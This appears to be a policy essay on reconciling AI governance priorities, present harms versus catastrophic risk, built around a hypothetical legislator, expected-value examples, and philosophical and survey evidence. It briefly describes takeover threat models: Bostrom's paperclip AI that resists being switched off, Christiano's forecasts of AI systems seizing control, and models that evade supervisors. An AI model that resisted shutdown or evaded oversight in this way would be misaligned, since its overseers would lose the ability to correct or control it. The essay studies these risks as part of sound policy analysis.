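# Can the dispute over AI priorities be reconciled? Facts, values and common ground between those who put present harms first and those who put catastrophe first

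## Who disagrees about AI priorities, and what it would mean to reconcile them

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which harms regulators should deal with first. Some point out that AI systems already discriminate against job applicants, help the authorities watch people and harm their users. Others point to the chance that more capable systems will kill vast numbers of people or escape human control. The dispute in its present form is roughly ten years old. It matters in practice because legislatures, funders and research institutes have limited money and staff.

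Suppose a state legislator likes two ideas for an AI bill, but her staff can write only one bill this session. The first would require companies that sell hiring software to have an outside auditor check every year whether it discriminates against women or minorities. The second would require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, to test each new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its supervisors.

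### The two positions

Present-harm priority is the position that governance should first address harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and harm to users. Its holders would tell the legislator to audit the hiring software, because applicants may be losing jobs because of it today, auditors already have methods to look for the fault, and applicants can do little themselves. The 2023 Schneier on Security essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* counts among these harms software that rates "feminine-coded résumés lower", racist policing, and traumatic, badly paid contract work in Kenya.

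The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is a leading proponent of this view. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* places her in a community with Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. In an interview with Durán (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru said that "magical machine gods don't exist". She thinks technology billionaires are seeking control when they warn that AI will bring utopia if they run it and apocalypse if anyone else does. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, makes a narrower objection. According to AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to the established field of risk assessment, which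 has standards for deciding whether such claims are substantiated. Her view is compatible with serious concern about AI systems failing dangerously.

Many people who put present harms first also claim that attention to future catastrophe takes attention, money or political will away from those harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a version of this distraction claim to Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who hold that talk of an imminent machine takeover diverts the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that a few firms already have. The distraction claim is about cause and effect, and researchers have tested it in experiments.

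Catastrophic-risk priority is the position that governance should first address the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The worst of these outcomes would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. People who hold this position would tell the legislator to write the testing bill, because a court can compensate a rejected applicant, however late, while extinction would leave no one to compensate. They add that AI capabilities are growing at an unpredictable pace, and that nobody yet has a method for ensuring that a very capable system's goals are compatible with human ones.

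Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since about 2001, wants governments to shut frontier development down. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, gave the position much of its scientific standing when they backed it publicly in 2023. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers took a milder position. They warned that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow it now.

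Some people prioritize catastrophic risk because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including people not yet born, are a key moral priority now. Strong longtermism holds that those effects are the dominant priority. But longtermism isn't necessary for prioritizing catastrophic risk. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing them within a decade, also has enough reason to do so.

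Two research communities stand behind the positions, AI ethics behind present-harm priority and AI safety behind catastrophic-risk priority. The match is loose. Justen notes that AI safety groups now worry about job loss, child safety and concentrated power as well as extinction. (He discloses that a major funder of AI safety work also funds his employer, a journalism centre.)

### From "presentists" and "futurists" to the field of 2026

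*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) was an early attempt to name the sides and reconcile them. Baum called them "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI that may come later. He traced the futurists to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to improve themselves would far surpass human intelligence. When such predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to see grand forecasts as embarrassing.

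The first presentists, then, were largely engineers protecting their field's reputation, and social justice had little to do with it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Social critics joined these sceptics after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the futurists a wide audience. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called the futurists' fears "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and gave racial and sexual discrimination as her main examples.

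Baum saw an irony in this. Opposition to racial bias rests on the principle that all lives count equally. Futurists extend that principle to people not yet born, who could greatly outnumber the living, and so give present cases of bias very little priority. As a remedy, he proposed dividing researchers instead by whether they pursue AI for its intellectual interest or for society's benefit.

The dispute broke into the open in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Other researchers who also wanted AI restrained replied that the letter left out harms the industry was already causing. Justen describes a second backlash in the same period, from accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. Much of that movement in the United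 States has since merged into what he calls the Tech Right, whose leading figures include the investor Marc Andreessen.

By 2026 many more people had joined the dispute. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes religious and populist sceptics on the American right who fear for workers' jobs and distrust the power of large technology firms. Unions have no single position. *The AI Factions*, Gage's guide to American AI politics, records that construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring, teachers' and professors' unions fund a campaign group that favours restrictions, and the actors' and writers' unions are fighting over consent and pay for training data. Gage also describes "AI populists", who treat surveillance, deepfakes and job loss both as real harms and as ways to organise people against concentrated wealth. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview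 about the same movement, notes that people have expressed populist anger mostly through protests and votes against data centres, and occasionally through violence.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, which drew public attention to AI safety (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*). The heads of several developers called for a slowdown, and critics of the industry were divided in their replies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, restated Crawford's complaint in almost the same words ten years on, adding data centres and AI weapons to the neglected harms. On the same day Evan Greer, director of a digital rights group that has campaigned for years against AI surveillance, responded differently in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*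 (2026). Greer distrusts the executives as much as Lennard does, but she believes them that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation that ensures accountability for harm already done and prevents future harm.

Baum's labels fit less well now than they did, because they sort people by how far ahead they look. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the futurists' concerns are already a matter for current legislators.

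### Why two camps is a caricature

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, first written in 2023, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) dispute the popular stereotype of two opposing camps. In this stereotype, the ethics camp cares about discrimination and inequality, sees the causes as social, dismisses excitement about AI as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. The other camp cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical, thinks the excitement is justified and believes competition between firms and states leaves individual developers little choice.

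They find that some of this holds up. The two communities do disagree about how likely it is that developers will one day build autonomous systems nobody can control. One expects this to become possible if development continues, and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The communities also differ in their values. Safety research tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, and to seek the greatest total benefit, while ethics research tends to give special weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The communities also come from different academic traditions and have often not talked to each other much.

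Both camps want regulation, doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and fear that flaws built in now will be hard to remove later. On many other questions, such as whether to publish powerful models openly or whether AI companies' power is anti-democratic, a person's camp is a poor guide to their view. The paper maps arguments from published writing but does not count how many people hold each combination of views. Its authors also wrote it to reduce polarisation, so their judgement that the common ground is "considerable" needs support from other kinds of evidence.

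Shared vocabulary makes the camps look more united than they are. Gage lists four uses of the word "safety" in American politics. AI safety groups use it to refer to extinction risk, AI ethics groups to bias and discrimination, and Donald Trump's populist base to the protection of children. The Tech Right hears it as an excuse for rules that favour big incumbents. A poll or bill that mentions "AI safety" can therefore draw support from people who want different things.

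People who have mapped the debate also disagree about how many groups there are. Gage counts six. *AI discourse analyzed*, a forum post, collected about 400,000 posts from some 740 prominent Twitter accounts, used an AI system to summarise each account's views, and sorted the summaries into five clusters, including "High P(doom)ers", who think catastrophe likely, and "Open Source Democratizers". None of the five names refers to present harms, which may reflect whose accounts were sampled. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, another forum post, counts three groups: "doomers", who fear extinction, "realists", who worry about present harms, and "boosters". It observes that on almost every important issue two of these groups side against the third, and which two depends on the issue. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, realists and boosters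 agree that extinction should not be a big worry now, and boosters and doomers agree that the technology is advancing extremely fast.

Present-harm priority and catastrophic-risk priority are positions on what to do first, so a legislator with a single bill to write still has to choose between them, even if their own views are mixed.

### Three things "reconciled" can mean

Gebru told Durán that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every single human, whereas AI could. His reply raises two disagreements. The first is over whether AI could kill everyone. This is a factual disagreement, meaning one about what is or will be the case, including how likely something is and what a measure would achieve. The second is over whether killing literally everyone is uniquely bad, far worse than a disaster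 that kills a great many people and spares the rest. This is a value disagreement, meaning one about what matters and how much, which would remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts.

Suppose the legislator has two advisers, one from each side. They could be reconciled by coming to agree on facts, such as how often hiring software discriminates and how likely a catastrophe is. They could come to share values, so that they weigh a wronged applicant against a small chance of mass death in the same way. Or they could support the same measure, whether or not they share the reasons. Any of these can happen without the others. Advisers can rank the harms differently despite identical forecasts, and can recommend the same vote without sharing forecasts or values.

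Factual disputes can continue after the evidence is in, and disputes over values can end. The table gives an example of each, in the top right and bottom left cells.

| | The advisers back the same bill | The advisers stay opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **They disagree about facts** | They doubt each other's word on whether the hiring software marks down women. An auditor submits matched pairs of résumés, and both accept the result. | They disagree about whether systems nobody has built yet will escape control. No test before the vote would satisfy both. |
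| **They disagree about values** | One wants outside auditors to protect applicants. The other wants a profession of auditors who can later inspect frontier models. Both back an auditing bill. | Each ranks a different group of victims first, and the budget pays for one team of inspectors. |

The question in the top right cell has a true answer, but the advisers may still argue about it for years, because all the evidence is indirect and each interprets new results according to what they already expect. In the bottom left cell, the advisers agree on a particular decision but not on the principles behind it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

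People can also act together without resolving a factual dispute. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and another puts it at one in a thousand. If both think testing is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds one in ten thousand, both will support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. They may still disagree about whether testing or auditing should come first. Agreement on a measure settles the question of priority only if there are enough resources for everything the sides agree on, or if one measure serves both sides' aims.

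### Which evidence bears on which meaning

Conceptual analysis has to come early because a claim like "frontier testing should come first" combines a forecast, a ranking of harms and a guess about what testing achieves, and these have to be separated before anyone can check them. The most direct evidence on whether the two sides could come to believe the same things comes from structured debates and joint forecasts. Opponents work through the same material and look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main issue. Some of these exercises set AI specialists against superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. If the participants converge, argument can bring the two sides to shared beliefs. Continued disagreement might come from missing data, stubbornness or an unspoken difference in values, and the result alone may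 not reveal which.

Moral philosophy can show whether two principles contradict each other or only give different weights to the same concerns. Surveys can estimate how many people hold each principle, and experiments can test whether reading about one kind of harm lowers concern about the other. Publication records are less informative, but they show whether the two research communities cite and work with each other, and so whether they have seriously tried to settle their differences.

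Theories of agreement explain how people with different values can support the same measure for a long time without either side giving way. Joint statements and laws show how often they have done so. A signature or a vote is good evidence that someone backed a text, but little evidence of why. It also doesn't show whether they would have backed the same text if legislators had had time for only one measure.

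## Conceptual analysis: how a priority divides into facts, values and judgements of what works

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when one spouse thinks their wedding anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. They disagree in attitude when their wishes cannot both be satisfied, as when they want to dine together but one wants music and the other wants quiet. In the second case, neither has made a mistake.

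Most moral disputes involve both disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes his example of a union and a company arguing over wages. The union wants higher wages and the company does not, which is a disagreement in attitude. They may also disagree in belief, about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson thought the moral issue would remain if they settled all these factual questions but still had different aims, and would be over if they came to want the same thing, even with some of the facts still in doubt.

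### The stipulation test

Stevenson's point suggests testing any dispute about priorities by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. For AI, it helps to do this in two steps, one for facts about the harms and one for facts about the remedies.

Suppose one of the legislator's two advisers backs the audits and the other backs the safety tests. Both then learn how often hiring software discriminates and how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. If they now recommend the same bill, they were disagreeing about the size of the risks. If they don't, they next learn how many applicants the audits would protect and how far the tests would lower the chance of catastrophe. If they then agree, they were disagreeing about what works. Any disagreement that remains is about values.

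Some disputes about AI would probably end if both sides agreed on the facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses a debate about controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and traces the differences between an optimist and a pessimist to three independent questions. The first is whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and four of their other technical disagreements follow from that forecast. The second is whether many well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one. The third is whether society's record of fixing dangerous technologies applies when a failure allows no second chance. All three concern how the technology behaves and whether people could recover from its failures. But neither debater was arguing for putting present harms first, so the analysis gives little evidence about how much of the wider dispute is factual.

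Anger doesn't reliably show that a disagreement is about values. Stevenson distinguished disagreement *in* attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes, which is a disagreement in belief because it concerns what somebody wants. Gebru's view that technology billionaires warn of apocalypse because they are seeking control is a claim about what they want, so evidence such as an executive's private emails could support it or count against it.

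The test has limits. Nobody can tell the advisers the true probability of a catastrophe, so they have to imagine accepting a particular figure, and some people will refuse if they find it absurd. Learning facts can also change people's values. Stevenson counted any factual statement as a reason if the speaker thought it likely to alter someone's attitudes. An adviser who learned in detail what happens to rejected applicants might come to care about them more.

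Stevenson also held the more controversial theory that moral judgements consist at least partly of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a rival view, in which moral disagreements are conflicts between beliefs, like disagreements about the age of the Earth. On this view, if one person thinks eating meat is wrong and another denies it, one of them is mistaken. The test works on either view, as long as the stipulated facts are not moral ones.

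### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People often describe the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels bundle together four separate dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether to study the challenges of current AI systems or of much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study AI's immediate effects on society or possible effects much further in the future.
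- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to favour those that may be especially large.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two are about time, while the last two are better understood as reasons for choosing a topic. Writers switch between them without noticing. For example, one career guide that Prunkl and Whittlestone examine defines near-term issues by when they arise, as those society is "grappling with today", but defines long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

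A topic can be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another, as when near-term capabilities have long-term impacts. Today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, and today's demand for data might permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone worked on such questions because they thought other researchers had neglected them.

The labels also hide people's reasons. Researchers may study current AI because they think that people alive today should come first, that advanced AI is too distant or too hard to predict, or that today's problems are as serious as any that will come later. The stipulation test would separate these researchers. Evidence that advanced AI was close and very dangerous might change the minds of those who had thought it distant, but it would not change a belief about whom to help first. Prunkl and Whittlestone read Andrew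 Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars as a third sort of doubt, about whether anyone can work "productively" on the problem yet. On this reading, Ng could accept that the danger was real and still decline to spend money on it.

Their main example of how the labels mislead is the quarrel between Oren Etzioni and Nick Bostrom. Etzioni wanted to show that experts did not share the fears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf: when did they think "we will achieve Superintelligence"? According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

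In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni's survey had not asked about a threat. They pointed out that Bostrom had explicitly said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was very worried. They also noted that the same figures could have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni replied with an apology for quoting a personal insult to Bostrom, but he maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that his survey had supplied some.

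Prunkl and Whittlestone think Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk from superintelligence in 2016. If so, agreeing on a date would not have helped. Even if both had accepted that superintelligence would arrive in 2050, Bostrom could still have said that the problem needed decades of preparation, and Etzioni that nobody could yet do anything useful about it.

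### A worked example: where to spend $100 million

A simple calculation shows how separate judgements combine into a priority. All the numbers in this example are invented except for two probabilities. Suppose a government has $100 million to spend either on present harms from AI or on preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. It values each option like this:

value of the $100 million = probability of the harm × people affected × share of the harm averted × moral weight

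Present harms are already happening, so their probability is 1. Suppose they are as bad as 100,000 deaths, and the money would prevent 1% of them. If we give these harms a moral weight of 1, the money does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths.

Suppose that spending the money on preventing catastrophe cuts the risk by one part in 100,000, so that a 20% risk becomes 19.9998%. For the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute obtained estimates of 20% from "concerned" experts and 0.12% from a "skeptical" group made up mainly of superforecasters. On average across all possible outcomes, the money would save 0.2 × 8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 16,000 lives if the risk is 20%, and 96 if it is 0.12%.

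So two officials can have the same values and agree about what the money can do, but still rank the options in opposite orders because one believes the experts and the other believes the superforecasters. The options are equally good if the probability is 1.25%, which lies between the two forecasts.

Changing the values alone can also reverse the ranking. Suppose an official accepts the 20% figure but gives present injustice 20 times the weight, because it falls on people who already carry heavy burdens and because others are responsible for it. Present harms now score 20,000 against 16,000. Or suppose an official accepts the 0.12% figure but thinks extinction would also deprive future generations of their lives, and counts those generations as 1,000 times the present one. The catastrophe option then scores about 96,000 against 1,000. (How many people might live in the future is partly a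 factual question. Whether the loss of their lives should count at all is a question of value.)

The ranking depends just as much on judgements of what works. If the risk is 20% but the money averts only a hundredth as much of the danger as the government assumed, the expected number of lives saved falls to 160 and present harms come first again.

| What the official assumes | Present harms | Catastrophe | Comes first |
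|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk | 1,000 | 16,000 | Catastrophe |
| 0.12% risk | 1,000 | 96 | Present harms |
| 20% risk, present injustice weighted 20 times | 20,000 | 16,000 | Present harms |
| 0.12% risk, future generations counted as 1,000 times the present one | 1,000 | about 96,000 | Catastrophe |
| 20% risk, a hundredth of the effect on catastrophe | 1,000 | 160 | Present harms |

The share averted is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. Researchers can test whether an audit reduces discrimination, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe prevented, so an estimate of one part in 100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Spending on present harms may also achieve less than expected. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a "Scoping Argument", which questions how tractable the recommendations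 of AI ethics are. At a 0.12% risk, the catastrophe option would do better only if the money for present harms achieved less than a tenth of what the government expects.

The same arithmetic can show whether two particular people could settle their differences by settling the facts. Consider the official who weights present injustice 20 times and gives future generations no weight, and the one who counts future generations as 1,000 times the present one. They would disagree at either forecast of the risk, 20% or 0.12%, and at any figure in between. But the first would switch to catastrophe if the risk exceeded 25%, and the second would switch to present harms if it fell below about one in 80,000. People with very different values can therefore have a crux, but only if the evidence could plausibly move them that far.

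### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts every harm in the same unit, which many people would object to whatever the numbers were. A woman rejected by biased software has arguably had her rights violated. If so, it may be wrong for a government to ask how many rejections equal a death, just as it would be wrong to let an employer discriminate in return for a large enough donation to a hospital. Giving rights violations a higher moral weight cannot represent this view, because a large enough number of other harms would still outweigh them at any finite weight.

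Duties to repair don't fit the formula either, because it has no term for who caused a harm or how long the victims have waited. If a public agency wrongly cut off someone's benefits because of a faulty algorithm, it owes that person a remedy, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. *Mind the Gap!* reports a related complaint from critics of AI safety, that putting existential risk first produces "deferred justice", in which equity has to wait until speculative dangers are dealt with.

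Another objection is to multiplying the chance of success by the number of lives at stake. In the 20% case, the 16,000 lives represent a two-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people. The money will almost certainly achieve nothing, whereas spending it on present harms would almost certainly prevent the equivalent of 1,000 deaths. At 0.12%, the chance of success is about one in 83 million, and the option is attractive only because of the weight given to future generations. Some people accept such bets because the stakes are so high. Others think the reasoning must be flawed if imagining a larger future is enough to outweigh any real injustice. People can therefore agree on the probabilities and on the worth of every life, yet still disagree about how to choose under uncertainty.

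The calculation also covers only one payment. If the first grants in a field do the most good, an official might spend the first $100 million on preventing catastrophe and the next $100 million on reducing present harms. If a government has a large budget and no fixed rule about priority, each of its two advisers could be right about how to spend part of the money.

### Present harms that build up to a catastrophe

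The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, separates the "proximate" risks of existing systems from the "structural" risks of more capable ones, but warns that weaknesses in dealing with proximate risks can make structural risks worse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed the idea in more detail.

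*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It acquires resources and resists being switched off because both help it make more paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

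The decisive and accumulative cases differ in their causes as well as their speed. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence affects almost everything at once. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage some part of the economy, politics or security. The damage spreads through particular connections between these parts, and each problem leaves people less able to correct the next.

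Her illustration is set in 2040. By then manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights have each done serious harm, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets, already made unstable by automated trading, collapse. Deepfakes have destroyed so much trust that people do not believe official information, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

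If this could happen, someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to fight disinformation and insecure software now. The idea also undercuts a contrast Geoffrey Hinton drew in 2023, when he told CNN that he did not consider Timnit Gebru's worries as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile apparently incompatible perspectives, and she proposes governing both kinds of risk together. Central bodies would control the development of the most advanced AI, much as international agreements limit nuclear weapons. A network of sector regulators would share data and watch for harms starting to compound.

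She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more closely connected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but does much less to explain why the survivors could not rebuild, which is what would make the collapse existential. She answers the objection that the gradual route is too complicated to predict by arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor it, though she grants that researchers still need ways to identify the dangerous thresholds and estimate the probabilities. Her scenario shows that the route is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

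The accumulative view also connects the subjects more than it settles their ranking. In the example with a 20% risk, suppose that spending on present harms also reduced the chance of the catastrophe. To match spending aimed directly at catastrophe, it would have to cut the risk by about one part in 107,000, almost as much as the direct spending does. Some measures, perhaps better security for power grids, might achieve that. Fairer hiring software probably would not, and Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk has existential implications. People who hold present-harm priority may also dislike the accumulative view because, although it gives them allies, it makes the rejected applicant's claim depend on whether her case contributes to the end of civilisation.

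### Forecasts of takeover within years

Bristow and colleagues criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term" partly because the timing is wrong. Bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and failures to control AI might cause serious harm within a decade. Some catastrophic-risk researchers have recently forecast much earlier dates for such harm.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a lone person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put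 the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

None of the AI researchers who answered Etzioni's survey in 2016 expected superintelligence by 2026. If Christiano is right, it could arrive before the second annual audit under the legislator's hiring-software law. Both the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and its impacts would then be near-term. Someone who wants to help those alive today could no longer reject putting catastrophe first just because the danger is far away. They would have to say that the forecast is wrong, that nothing useful can be done, or that present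 injustice still matters more.

Short forecasts make a danger more urgent, but they also reduce the number of measures that would help in time. A research programme that needs five years cannot prevent a takeover next year. Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate that better security could take six to 12 months. Kasirzadeh's gradual route also becomes somewhat less important, because harms that compound until 2040 cannot cause a catastrophe by 2029.

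How bad a "takeover" would be is also a question of value. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in one, and that it would end human self-determination even if nobody did. So his probabilities cannot simply replace the 20% in the example, which assumed that everyone would die. Two people could agree with his forecast and still disagree about how bad a takeover with no deaths would be compared with today's discrimination, surveillance and poverty.

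People who doubt a forecaster may find his forecast for next year as speculative as one for 2100. The dispute is then about certainty rather than time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treated the two as separate dimensions. Waiting a year may do little to settle it. Suppose someone thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the chance of takeover next year at 10% and one who puts it at 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, she should still give the first forecaster about a 48% chance of being right, because both thought an uneventful year was by far the most likely outcome.

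## Philosophical arguments that the values are incompatible, and the replies

People who weigh the same harms differently can often still compromise. Some critics think this dispute is different, because the values behind present-harm priority and catastrophic-risk priority contradict each other and nobody could consistently hold both. The best case for their view has three premises:

1. Catastrophic-risk priority lets the vast number of people who might live in the future outweigh everyone AI harms today.
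2. One side asks which policy does the most good. The other asks whom AI has wronged, who has the authority to decide and who must repair the damage.
3. The AI safety movement ultimately wants superior beings to replace humanity, an ideal it inherited from eugenics, so nobody who values the people alive now can share its aims.

If all this is true, the two sides might occasionally vote together, but neither could accept the other's reasons.

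### Premise 1: possible future people outweigh people harmed now

The conflict is real for anyone who accepts strong longtermism. Suppose the future could contain 100 trillion people (an invented figure), and $100 million would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. On average, that saves 100,000 lives. If spending the same money on present harms does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, as in the earlier allocation example, then reducing extinction risk comes first. The same reasoning applies to each further $100 million for as long as money can buy such tiny reductions, so none would go to present harms such as biased software rejecting applicants.

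According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, this argument "overshoots". On the invented figures, a government should let tens of thousands of its own citizens die for a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk. Most people's concern for the existence of future generations is limited, so they would not accept such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument. They offer another one, which counts only people already alive:

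- They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war.
- If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
- Spread evenly over the century, the risk is about 1.85% per decade.
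- They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of under 9 billion. Each American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03% per decade. It falls to about 1% after allowing for people who would die of something else first.

That is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. The same method gives just under 0.6% for AI alone.

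American regulators already count each death that a safety rule prevents as a benefit, typically of $10 million or more. Suppose a programme cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. On average it would save about 190,000 American lives, worth $1.9 trillion, so it would be worth funding if it cost less than that. Shulman and Thornley argue that many available measures pass this kind of cost-benefit test. They also think a government that applied the test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist government would.

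Their case depends heavily on the probabilities. They call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they note that machine learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were reworded. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% by 2100, or roughly 0.016% per decade. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, eliminating the risk would save about 54,000 American lives per decade on average, worth some $540 billion. So even a sceptic could support spending billions on prevention if the spending were effective, but nobody has measured whether a law on testing frontier models would be.

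Counting only present people also affects how long a government should be willing to delay AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would lead to medicine that prevented a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 6 million more deaths, about the number expected from a one-in-1,300 chance of killing everyone alive. Someone who counts only present people should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 1,300. A strong longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people should accept it if it lowers the risk by more than one in 17 million. The two would agree to delay a dangerous system but disagree about delaying a fairly safe one.

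Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't make preventing catastrophe the top priority. Audits of hiring software might pass too, and a government that applied the test consistently would then fund both, but a legislator with time for only one bill would still have to compare them.

Trust is another problem. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, advises people in AI safety to talk less about the far future. He is a mathematician who works mostly on the safety side, and he still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but he considers it "unnecessarily roundabout" when everyone now alive may be at risk within years. A critic could answer that a movement that changes only its public reasons will return to its private ones when it has power. Shulman and Thornley anticipate a similar worry. They want longtermists to commit themselves to cost-benefit analysis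 in politics, even where their own view would demand more, though opponents would still have to believe that commitment. Under this approach, governments would fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, only as far as present voters were willing to pay for them.

### Premise 2: the most good, or who has been wronged

Someone who maximises expected good picks the policy with the highest total, as in the allocation example, so the rejected applicant gets nothing if the money does more good elsewhere. Someone concerned with justice wants to know whether the employer or the software company wronged the applicant, who had the authority to let a machine decide, and who owes her a remedy, and comparing totals doesn't settle any of these questions.

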